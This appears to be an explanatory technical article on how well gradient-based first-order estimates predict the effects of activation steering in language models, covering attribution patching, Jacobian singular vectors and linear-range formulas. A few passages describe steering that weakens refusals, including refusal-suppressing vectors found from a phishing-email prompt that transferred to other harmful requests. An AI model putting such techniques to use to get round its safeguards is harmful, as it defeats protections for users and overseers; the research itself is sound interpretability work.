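# How well first-order local estimates predict the effects of activation steering

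## What is activation steering, and what is a first-order estimate of its effect?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. The researcher adds a fixed vector to the numbers passing through a chosen point in the network. A well-chosen vector can make the model's text more cheerful or more truthful, or make the model less likely to refuse a request. Finding such a vector takes many trials, so researchers look for quick calculations that predict what a given vector will do. Many of these calculations are first-order estimates, which use the output's response to a tiny amount of the vector and assume that a larger amount has a proportionally larger effect.

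Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and works on them in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it holds a list of numbers, the activation, with 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The layers add to this list rather than replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the activation after layer $\ell$ as

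$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input token, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of a second module that transforms each position separately. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises the sum and multiplies it by a fixed output matrix $W_U$. The result is one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

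Steering replaces one activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering direction and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The push reaches the output by two routes. It stays in the running sum all the way up, and every later layer also takes it in as part of its input and responds to it.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave the method its best-known early form in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, with sentiment as their main example. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In a larger test on film reviews,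 Llama 3 continued negative reviews in a positive tone 42% of the time without steering and 67% of the time with it. Steering also made the text worse. Its perplexity under a separate model, which measures how improbable the text is under that model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to perturb activations in 2020, and Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent in 2022. Turner and colleagues later made a steering vector from only two short prompts, by subtracting the activations for one from the activations for the other.

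### Where candidate directions come from

A single pair of words gives a noisy steering vector, so researchers now usually average over many texts. The mean difference is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. For example, in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) sampled 500 responses from a model instructed to display a trait such as joy and another 500 that showed the opposite trait or no particular trait, then subtracted the second group's average activation from the first's.

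A probe can also supply a direction. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a concept from activations. Its weights form a vector $w$ with the same number of entries as the activation, so $w$ can serve as $v$. Sparse autoencoders supply directions without labelled concepts. They are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned dictionary. As Barez and colleagues note, these dictionaries can contain millions of features, and each feature is a possible steering direction.

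Testing every combination of steering strength and layer is impractical. Turner and colleagues typically searched strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. Covering every whole-number combination in those ranges would mean testing 342 settings for a single vector, each on a set of prompts.

### The steering effect and the gradient estimate

To predict an effect one first has to say what would count as one. Let $m$ be an output score, any number that depends on what the model does: the logit of "great" minus the logit of "awful" after the words "The film was", say. Write $m(h)$ for its value when the activation is $h$. The steering effect is

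$$E(\alpha) = m(h + \alpha v) - m(h)$$

which takes one run with the push and one without.

The alternative that takes less compute starts from the gradient $\nabla m$, which lists the derivative of the score $m$ with respect to each entry of $h$. Each derivative is the ratio of the change in the score to a tiny change in that entry, with the other entries held fixed. A push along $v$ changes every entry at once, each in proportion to the matching entry of $v$, so the slope of the score along $v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, $\nabla m \cdot v$.

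This slope is the first term of a Taylor expansion, the standard way of writing a smooth function near a point as a series of ever higher powers:

$$E(\alpha) = \alpha\,\nabla m \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v + \dots$$

$H$ (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives, and $v^\top H v$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the activation moves along $v$. The gradient estimate keeps only the first term. Researchers often add $v$ at several token positions, in which case the estimate is the sum of the slopes at those positions.

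The first-order estimate is useful because it takes little compute. One forward run and one backward run through the network give the whole gradient. After that, each candidate steering vector needs only a dot product, about 2,300 multiplications for Gemma-2-2B. Attribution patching saves compute in the same way when estimating the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt.

The estimate's error depends on the size of the push. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms left out of first-order steering formulas grow with the square of the push, so doubling the push roughly quadruples them but only doubles the estimate. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses a first-order approximation to turn small trained weight changes into steering vectors. It bounds the approximation's error in terms of the Hessian, so the approximation is good where the curvature is small.

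In practice, steering uses large pushes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures strength relative to the median length of the activations at the steered layer. The model's answers often became incoherent at strengths above 1.0, so the experiments used 1.0, which makes the push as long as a typical activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests vectors that make a model carry out a task. A push as large as the change that the task itself produces in the activation had almost no effect, and only the conventional, much larger push changed the answer. Both findings place the strengths used in practice far from the point where the gradient is exact. Neither proves that the response curves are bent, since a straight line with a gentle slope would also require a large push.

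### The Jacobian, the logit lens and the probe

The Jacobian extends the gradient from a single score to a list of outputs. Let $h$ be the activation at a middle layer and $h_{\text{final}}$ the activation after the last layer. The Jacobian $J = \partial h_{\text{final}} / \partial h$ is a table with one row for each entry of $h_{\text{final}}$ and one column for each entry of $h$. Each cell holds the rate at which that final entry changes with that middle one. Multiplying $J$ by $\alpha v$ gives the first-order shift of the final activation. Multiplying that shift by the Jacobian of the normalisation and then by $W_U$ gives the first-order shift of every logit. The gradient of any score computed from the logits follows from the same chain of products.

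*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over a thousand prompts to get a "Jacobian lens", which lists the words that an activation tends to promote across many contexts. The averaged matrix is less accurate on any one prompt, but each layer needs only one matrix for all prompts.

The logit lens is an older, cruder method that applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to a middle-layer activation, skipping the later layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes it as the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J$ is the identity matrix, so a direction at layer 10 is interpreted as if it were at the output.

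For steering, this amounts to keeping one of the push's two routes and discarding the other. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

$$\text{LN}\left(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\right) W_U$$

where LN is the final normalisation and $R(\alpha)$ gathers everything that the later layers contribute, including their response to the push. (They write the output matrix transposed.) The logit lens drops $R(\alpha)$. If a middle-layer direction has no bearing on any word until layer 20 converts it into one, the gradient registers it and the logit lens reads nothing. If later layers cancel a direction that already points at "great", the logit lens gives a high reading and the gradient is near zero.

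*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) justifies using the logit lens for steering with the approximation $C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$, where $d$ is the added vector and $C$ is normalisation followed by the output matrix. But normalisation roughly divides a vector by its own length, so $C(d)$ is nearly the same for $d$ and $10d$. A logit-lens reading of a direction alone can therefore suggest which words adding the vector favours and which directions favour them most, but it cannot give the size of the effect at a particular strength.

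A probe score is even further removed from the quantity of interest. Adding $\alpha v$ changes a linear probe's raw score by exactly $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ at any strength, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, but this is a fact about the classifier. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model makes no use of what it detects. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the concept, or the later layers may ignore the information. In the first-order formula, $w$ replaces $\nabla m$, and nothing in the probe's training makes the two vectors similar.

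### The choice of output score

Everything so far depends on $m$, and researchers use several choices of it. The logit difference between two tokens is common because it is close to what the network computes. Apart from the normalisation, the output matrix turns additions to the residual stream into additions to the logits. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* uses the difference of two log-probabilities, which equals the logit difference because the log-softmax subtracts the same constant from both logits.

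A first-order estimate can be exact for a logit difference but wrong for the corresponding probability. In an invented example, the model chooses only between "great" and "awful", the logit difference starts at −2.2, and each unit of steering strength raises it by exactly 1. The first-order estimate of the logit difference is then exact at every strength. The probability $p$ of "great" starts at 0.10, where its slope is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 per unit. At strength 4, the estimated rise in probability is 0.36, but the actual rise is 0.76. At strength 12, the estimated rise is 1.08, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1, and the actual rise is 0.90. The error comes entirely from the S-shaped curve that converts the logit difference to a probability. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) expands the same curve to second order for the probability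 that a sparse autoencoder feature becomes active under steering.

The choice can also change which direction ranks highest. On a single prompt of this two-word kind, $p(1-p)$ multiplies every direction's slope equally, so the ranking stays the same. In an average over many prompts, it gives the most weight to prompts where $p$ is near 0.5, so a direction that works mainly on those prompts ranks higher.

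Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed mean-difference steering over the full vocabulary in a simplified model, then checked the predicted probability curves on eleven language models. As steering gets stronger, most single tokens, including those that belong to the target concept, rise in probability, peak and then fall as a handful of tokens comes to dominate. In the simplified model, the falling tokens eventually drop below their starting probability, so a positive first-order estimate ends up with the wrong sign. The total probability of the concept follows an S-curve instead.

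In their analysis, cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts real text, has no linear term in the steering strength $\alpha$. Near zero strength it grows with $\alpha^2$, whatever the steering direction. This is because the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the model's probability for that token minus the token's actual frequency, and in a perfectly trained model the two are equal. Real models are not perfectly trained, and on an individual text the derivative is rarely zero. But in the experiments the average loss was also U-shaped around zero strength, and because the gradient is near zero at the bottom of the U, a first-order estimate predicts little of the damage from steering.

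People often care about a score that judges finished text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had a second language model mark whether the concept was present. Sampling picks discrete words, so ordinary backpropagation cannot carry a gradient from the second model's judgement back to the activation. Researchers who want a gradient estimate have to compute it on a different score, typically a next-token score, and hope that the judged score changes with it. An accurate estimate for one score $m$ does not guarantee an accurate prediction of another.

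### Sign, ranking and size

Asking whether the estimate works combines three questions that can have different answers. The examples below use three invented directions, all at strength 4, with the logit difference as the score.

| Direction | Slope $\nabla m \cdot v$ | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The estimates correctly predict that all three pushes raise the score. They also rank the pushes correctly, with A first, B second and C third, so Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the two orderings and runs from −1 to 1, is 1. But the estimated sizes are wrong, and no single correction factor would fix them, because the estimate is 2.5 times the actual effect for A and only about 1.1 times for C. Someone could therefore use the estimates to choose the best of the three pushes, but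 not to set its strength. For a shift of 2.5, the estimate for A gives a strength of about 1.7, but even a strength of 4 is too weak.

A small change to the last column can make either the ranking or a sign wrong without affecting the other. If A's measured effect were 1.8, B's would be larger, so the estimated ranking would be wrong even though every sign was still correct. If C's were −0.3, the estimate would have the wrong sign for C, but the ranking would still be correct.

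For a small enough push, the Taylor expansion gets all three right, provided that the slopes are not zero and not tied. At the strengths used in practice, it guarantees none of them. Even the sign, which people are most inclined to take for granted, can be wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis that tests mean-difference steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions, starts from the observation that vectors which work on average can do nothing on some samples and push others the wrong way. A slope averaged over many prompts hides these differences.

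The sign and size of a steering effect may have different causes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined how steering one behaviour affects others. The size of the change in another behaviour depended largely on that behaviour itself, while the direction depended on how it interacted with the steered behaviour. The direction was harder to forecast.

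## How is a gradient estimate computed for many directions at once?

Suppose a researcher has 16,384 candidate directions and 100 prompts. Measuring the effect of steering with each direction on each prompt, at a single strength, would take about 1.6 million runs of the model. Gradient estimates for the same candidates take 100 forward runs and 100 backward runs, and doubling the number of candidates adds almost no computation.

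### One backward run per prompt

The software first runs the model on one prompt without steering and keeps the intermediate activations in memory. The researcher computes the output score $m$ from the final logits. A backward pass then applies the chain rule, starting with the gradient of $m$ at the last layer, which is a single vector. The software multiplies this vector by the transposed Jacobian of the top layer to get the gradient one layer lower, and repeats the step until it reaches the layer where the steering vector will be added. Each step turns one vector into another, so the software never has to write out a full Jacobian. Neural networks are trained with the same backpropagation, but here the weights stay fixed and the researcher keeps the gradients with respect to the activations.

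Write $g_t$ for the gradient at token position $t$. The slopes at several positions add up, so the researcher can sum the gradients first:

$$\sum_t g_t \cdot v = \Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) \cdot v = g \cdot v$$

The candidate directions enter the calculation only at the last step, as the rows of a matrix $V$. Multiplying $V$ by the gradient $g$ gives all their slopes. For Gemma-2-2B, this takes about 38 million multiplications for 16,384 candidates, whereas a forward run of a model with two billion weights takes roughly two billion multiplications for every token.

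The average slope across prompts equals the dot product of $v$ with the average gradient, so one can average the gradients first and then take one dot product per direction. Alternatively, one can keep every prompt's gradient and build a table of slopes with a row for each direction and a column for each prompt. The table takes little more computation and preserves differences between prompts that the average hides. For example, a direction with slopes of 2.0 and −1.9 on two prompts has the same average as a direction with a slope of 0.05 on both, even though the estimated effects on each prompt are very different.

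Backpropagation is efficient for one score and many directions, but it needs a separate backward pass for each score. Forward-mode differentiation is better for one direction and many scores. It starts from $v$ and multiplies by each later layer's Jacobian in turn, so a single pass gives the first-order change in every logit.

The slope is proportional to the length of the candidate vector $v$, so a long candidate outranks a short one that points the same way. Rescaling all candidates to a common length, or to the lengths the researcher intends to use, makes the ranking fair.

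Among vectors of equal length, the one in the direction of $g$ has the largest slope. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2024) studies such gradients directly. The method propagates a fixed weighting of the logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", backwards along a chosen path of sublayers. It holds the attention weights constant, which makes the rest of each attention sublayer linear, and replaces other nonlinear parts with first-order approximations. The dot product of the resulting vector with a steering direction gives the part of the slope due to that path, excluding any effect of steering on which tokens the model attends to.

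They computed these vectors with and without differentiating through the normalisation steps, and the cosine similarity between the two versions never fell below 0.998. Skipping this differentiation therefore barely changes a ranking of directions. It changes the scale, however, because the derivative of the normalisation depends on the length of the activation, so a vector computed this way cannot give the size of an effect.

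They also define a coupling coefficient between two scores with gradients $y_1$ and $y_2$, equal to $y_1 \cdot y_2 / \lVert y_1 \rVert^2$, and use it to estimate how far the model's outputs on two tasks move together. In steering, the coefficient is the first-order change in the second score from a push along $y_1$ that raises the first score by one unit to first order.

### Attribution patching, and how it differs from steering

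The practice of scoring interventions by a dot product with a stored gradient comes from work on activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described the gradient version in 2023, after developing it with a team at Anthropic. His worked example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". A corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Activation patching inserts one clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how far the score moves back towards "Mary". Attribution patching estimates the movement as

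$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run.

Attribution patching gets the activations from two forward runs and the gradients for every component from one backward run. Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads (the parallel units inside attention modules). On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward runs. A backward run takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of four forward runs and is about 30,000 times faster.

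Nanda recommended the approximation for finding candidates to check with real patches. He found that it worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream, where steering vectors are usually added.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to the connections between components. They ranked connections by the absolute value of the estimate, kept the top ones and compared the result with circuits that earlier researchers had found for three tasks. On two of the tasks, this recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, a search that uses real patches. The estimates were useful for selecting connections even though they predicted effect sizes poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 against measured patches on the one task where the researchers checked.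 Because the ranking used absolute values, it did not test whether the signs were right.

Syed and colleagues warn about using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, as the score. The divergence from the unsteered output is zero for the unmodified model and can never be negative, so the unmodified model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. If $m$ were this divergence, the estimate would be zero for every steering direction.

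The same formula estimates the effect of steering, with $\alpha v$ in place of the difference between activations. In patching, that difference changes with every pair of prompts and sets the size of the intervention, and the patched activation is one that the model produced on a real text. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, at a strength the researcher chooses, and $h + \alpha v$ may be unlike any activation that the model produces without steering.

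Attribution patching and mean-difference steering also differ in how they average over pairs. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the activations of a pair, and $g$ the gradient. Attribution patching averages the products $\delta \cdot g$ over pairs, whereas the slope for mean-difference steering is the average $\delta$ times the average $g$. A component can therefore score highly under attribution patching and still supply a useless steering vector. For example, suppose one entry of the activation has $\delta = 1$ and $g = 1$ on one pair, and $\delta = -1$ and $g = -1$ on another. The average attribution score is 1, but the mean difference is zero, so the steering vector is zero in that entry.

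### Dividing the slope among later features

A slope predicts that a push will raise the score without explaining how. Steering attribution divides the slope among the features of one later layer, usually sparse autoencoder features. Let $f_i$ be the activity of feature $i$ at that layer. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dE}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{df_i}{d\alpha} + \text{remainder}$$

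Each term multiplies the rate at which the push changes a feature by the rate at which that feature changes the score. The remainder covers the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. At $\alpha = 0$, the whole sum equals $\nabla m \cdot v$, the slope from the backward pass.

As an illustration, suppose that a direction has a slope of 1.5 and that only three later features respond to it.

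| Feature | Change in feature per unit of strength | Change in score per unit of feature | Share of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Q | −0.4 | −1.5 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Remainder | | | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.50 |

Feature Q lowers the score, and the push weakens Q, so Q has a positive share.

The shares add up to the total only if every route from the push to the output passes through the chosen layer. The residual stream meets this condition if the sum covers all token positions. Features that describe only the output of one MLP module do not, because part of the push bypasses the module through the residual stream and needs its own term. Adding the shares of features from two different layers would count the same effect twice, once in each layer. Nanda notes the same restriction for attention heads, where the attributions of all heads in layer 7 add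 up to the layer's attribution, but those of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 cannot be combined in this way.

One backward run gives $\partial m / \partial f_i$ for all features, and one forward-mode pass gives $df_i / d\alpha$ for all features but only one direction. Researchers would therefore normally apply the method to a few directions that a less compute-intensive ranking has already selected. The method also misses some features at zero strength. Many autoencoders set a feature to exactly zero until its input crosses a threshold, so a feature below its threshold has a derivative of zero and a share of zero at $\alpha = 0$, even if strong steering would switch it on.

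The pattern of feature Q occurs in real models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The paper traced positive answers to features that respond to the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise promote the answer "No".

In the same experiments, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often and steered with the difference between the two vectors in each pair, once in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection. A first-order estimate always gives $v$ and $-v$ opposite signs, so it must be wrong about at least one direction in each of these pairs.

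### Searching without a target score

A researcher who has no score in mind and wants to find out what a model can be steered towards can use the layer-to-layer Jacobian $J$ instead of the gradient. $J$ maps a small change at a source layer to the resulting change at a later target layer. Its singular value decomposition lists perpendicular directions at the source layer, called right singular vectors, in order of how strongly $J$ amplifies them. The first is the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\lVert Jv \rVert$, and its singular value $\sigma_1$ is the factor by which $J$ amplifies it. Each later vector maximizes $\lVert Jv \rVert$ among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *an exploration of the j lens* applies the same decomposition to the Jacobian from a layer to the logits, which gives the unit directions with the largest first-order effect on the output.

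Writing out $J$ for Qwen3-14B, with 5,120 entries per activation, would take 5,120 backward runs for a single token position. Power iteration finds the top singular vector without writing out $J$. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $J$ with a forward-mode derivative, multiplies the result by the transpose of $J$ with a backward run, rescales and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of the vector along singular vector $i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, the part along the first singular vector grows relative to the part along the second by a factor of 2.25 per round, or about 58 after five rounds. Running several vectors at once, and making them perpendicular again after each round, gives the top few directions.

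In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand call the method Power Steering and report that it takes about 15 forward runs for each pair of layers. They compared it with contrastive activation addition and MELBO on Qwen3-14B. Contrastive activation addition uses the mean difference in activations between paired examples. Like Power Steering, MELBO looks for a vector that changes a later layer as much as possible, but it optimises a push of finite size through the full nonlinear network. They tested the methods on seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI, scoring them by the logit difference at the first answer token and by a second language model's judgement of sampled text.

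Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than contrastive activation addition, and their vectors transferred better between evaluations. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the first-token score, but MELBO had a modest advantage on the judged text. The local linear map was therefore nearly as good for finding directions as an optimisation that accounts for the nonlinearity, at least on these evaluations. These results do not establish that a singular value predicts how much the behaviour will change.

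A singular value does not predict the sign, ranking or size of steering effects on a particular behaviour. The decomposition determines each vector only up to its sign, since $v$ and $-v$ are amplified equally, so a researcher has to try both. And $\sigma_1$ measures movement at the target layer in any direction. If $g'$ is the gradient of a score at the target layer, the slope of that score along $v$ is $g' \cdot Jv$, which can be zero even for the most strongly amplified direction. The method works best where a large internal change is likely to change behaviour. Ayyub and Strand found useful vectors most easily on prompts where the model has to choose between two options. A single prompt asking for a phishing email gave them vectors that suppress refusal, and these also worked on some other categories of harmful request.

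*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about sensitive directions. It examines the directions of strongest curvature for steering, and relates their effect on the logits to the Jacobian of the later layers, which varies erratically from input to input. Steering with only the part of a mean-difference vector that lies along these directions went the wrong way in all 36 tested combinations of model, task and layer. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way ranged from 53% to 100%.

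These results can be partly reconciled. Curvature directions and singular vectors are related but not identical, because curvature also depends on the steering objective. More importantly, the training examples fix the sign of a mean difference in advance, but someone using a singular vector can test both signs and keep the better one. Both sets of findings would make sense if the model were highly sensitive to these directions but the sign of the effect were unpredictable.

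### Steering vectors from weight adapters

A derivative can also produce a steering vector instead of scoring one. *First-Order Steering* takes its weight changes from LoRA adapters, each trained to teach one behaviour. Multiply an adapter by a number $s$, so that $s = 0$ is the original model and $s = 1$ the fully adapted one, and let $h'(s)$ be the activation at some layer. To first order,

$$h'(s) \approx h + s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}$$

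which has the form of steering with strength $s$ and the derivative as the direction. The derivative differs from prompt to prompt, so the method averages it over a set of conversations. With several adapters, each supplies its own vector, and the researcher combines behaviours by adding the vectors.

The error has two parts. Dropping the higher terms shifts the activation by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 \sum_i \max \left| \frac{\partial^2 h'_i}{\partial s^2} \right|$$

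for a single adapter, where the sum runs over the entries of the activation and the maximum over strengths between 0 and $s$. Using an average vector adds an error on each prompt. Its mean square is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between two activations in the data and $Q$ bounds how fast the derivative changes from one activation to another. Both bounds concern the activation at the steered layer. They limit the gap between the steered activation and the one that the adapted weights would have produced, and leave open how much that gap alters the text.

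The experiments used adapters trained on three models to produce elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language, and steered at one layer. Averaged over the models and over single and combined behaviours, classifiers detected the target behaviour in 42.6% of cases for vectors from adapters that were simply added together. A variant that also trains correction terms to keep the second derivatives small scored 46.4%, compared with 27.4% for contrastive activation addition and 30.3% for the best competing method. Most of the advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the variant scored 64.7% and the best competitor 25.4%. On Gemma-4-E2B, the variant led by only 0.7 percentage points.

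The adapters reached 78.2% when merged into the weights, so the vectors lose almost half of the effect they approximate. The linear approximation may not explain the whole loss, because the merged adapters act at every layer and the vectors act at only one.

### Directions with the same estimate

A gradient $g$ gives many directions the same estimate. If $v_0$ is perpendicular to $g$, then $g \cdot (v + v_0) = g \cdot v$, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ receive the same estimate. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors perpendicular to a given gradient span 2,303 of the 2,304 dimensions. For $v$ and $v + v_0$ to receive the same estimate on every logit, $v_0$ must meet the stricter condition $Jv_0 = 0$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits. The vectors that meet this condition make up the null space of $J$.

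*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that if the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as $v$. Observing small pushes therefore cannot identify one of them as the model's "true" direction for a concept. The mathematics is sound for the linear approximation. The paper also claims that the equivalence holds in practice at ordinary strengths, but the evidence for this claim is weaker.

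Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with mean differences for five traits such as politeness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added. Classifiers scored the outputs almost the same, with an average standardised difference of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. But a vector perpendicular to $v$ need not lie in the null space of $J$. To estimate the size of the null space, they counted the directions in which activations hardly vary across 200 prompts. Those need not be the directions that later layers ignore. If each prompt contributed one activation, the activations could have varied in at most 199 independent directions, out of 4,096 in Llama.

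Their own logit measurements support the same conclusion. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the next-token logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. The added vectors had a large effect on the logits, even though they barely changed the trait classifiers' scores.

True null-space vectors can part company too, once the push is large enough. For a single score, the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion give the difference between the effects of $v + v_0$ and $v$ as

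$$\alpha^2\left(v^\top H v_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_0^\top H v_0\right)$$

Suppose that both directions have a slope of 0.8, that $v^\top H v_0$ is zero and that $v_0^\top H v_0$ is 0.2. The gradient estimate is then the same for both directions, 0.8 at strength 1 and 8 at strength 10. To second order, however, their effects differ by 0.1 at strength 1 and by 10 at strength 10. Because $J$ changes with the prompt, its null space does too, so two directions with the same slope on one prompt can have different slopes on another. When candidates have the same gradient estimate, the only way to distinguish their effects is to run the model with each push applied.

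## How far can activations be pushed before the linear estimate fails?

Researchers can also use the Taylor series that distinguishes directions with equal slopes to roughly estimate how large a push can be before the linear estimate fails. This requires two more derivatives of the output score, which they can compute at the unsteered activation before running the model with any push.

### A range from three derivatives

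Along a single direction $v$, the derivatives of the score are plain numbers. Let $g$ be the slope $\nabla m \cdot v$, $H$ the curvature along $v$, and $T$ the third derivative, which is the rate at which the curvature changes. Up to the third power of the strength, the steering effect is

$$E(\alpha) \approx g\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}H\alpha^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}T\alpha^3$$

The gradient estimate is $g\alpha$, and the other two terms are its error. How far the linear range extends depends on how much error one accepts. Let $\tau$ be the tolerance, as a fraction of the estimate. The range ends where the two error terms, both counted as positive, add up to that fraction:

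$$\frac{|H|\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{|T|\alpha^3}{6} = \tau|g|\alpha$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ and multiplying by 6 leaves a quadratic equation, $|T|\alpha^2 + 3|H|\alpha - 6\tau|g| = 0$, with the positive solution

$$\alpha_\tau = \frac{-3|H| + \sqrt{9H^2 + 24\,\tau\,|g|\,|T|}}{2|T|}$$

For example, take $g = 0.4$, $H = 0.2$, $T = 0.12$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The equation becomes $0.12\alpha^2 + 0.6\alpha - 1.2 = 0$, which gives a range of about 1.53. At that strength, the linear term is 0.612, the quadratic term is 0.234 and the cubic term is 0.072. The quadratic and cubic terms add up to 0.306, which is half the linear term and so matches the tolerance $\tau$. The total effect is 0.919, or 1.5 times the linear estimate.

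Counting both error terms as positive makes the formula conservative. If $T$ were −0.12 instead, the two terms would partly cancel and the error would stay below half the estimate up to a strength of about 6.5, though the formula would still give 1.53.

Within the range, and as far as the third-order series is accurate, the estimate has the right sign for any tolerance below 1, but it may still rank directions in the wrong order. With $\tau = 0.5$, each effect lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times its estimate, so two directions are certain to be ranked correctly only if one estimate is more than three times the other. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1 reduces that ratio to about 1.2 but also shortens the range in the example from 1.53 to 0.37.

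A short range can have two causes. The response may bend sharply, or the slope may be close to zero, in which case even a slight bend exceeds the tolerance. The second case may be harmless, since the error can be tiny in absolute terms. For the KL divergence from the unsteered output, the slope is exactly zero and the formula gives a range of zero at every tolerance. *FishBack* (2026) therefore compares the third-order error in this divergence with the quadratic term. The error stays below a fraction $\eta$ of the quadratic term for pushes no longer than $\eta\kappa/2C$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature among the allowed directions and $C$ bounds the third-order error. (The bound $C$ holds only up to some reference length, so the push has to stay below that too.)

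Both formulas depend on local derivatives, not on how a researcher found the direction. Nearly parallel vectors can differ in how far they can be pushed before the linear estimate fails. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, removing the part of a steering vector along the most curved directions typically left a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original, but lowered the upper bound on its curvature by a median factor of 4.

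### Predicted and measured ranges

The three-derivative formula leaves out the fourth and higher powers, so only experiments can show whether it works on real models. The main test is in *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a single author. The post links to a repository of code and proofs but appears to have no accompanying paper, so its numbers are weaker evidence than those of a reviewed or replicated study.

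The author tested eight language models with at most three billion weights: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Gemma-2-2B, two Pythia models and two Mamba models, which are not transformers. Each model processed 120 inputs. The steering directions came from seven methods, with random directions for comparison. For each direction and input, the author predicted the range from the derivatives of the model's loss, then pushed the activation along the direction to find the largest strength at which the change in loss still passed a linearity test.

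The correlation between predicted and measured ranges was between 0.49 and 0.80, depending on the model. If these are ordinary Pearson correlations, the prediction explains between a quarter and two-thirds of the variation. That is enough to tell directions with long ranges from those with short ones. But even a high correlation wouldn't mean the predicted values are right, because a formula that always gave a third of the true range would have a correlation of 1. The figures cover only the cases where the author could resolve both ranges.

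At strength 1, most pushes were outside the linear range. The author grouped the results by combination of model, layer and direction-finding method, which gave 43 groups. The linearity test failed on 92% of inputs in the median group and 52% in the best group. A wider summary of data from all eight models had a median failure rate of 89.2% and a minimum of 38.8%.

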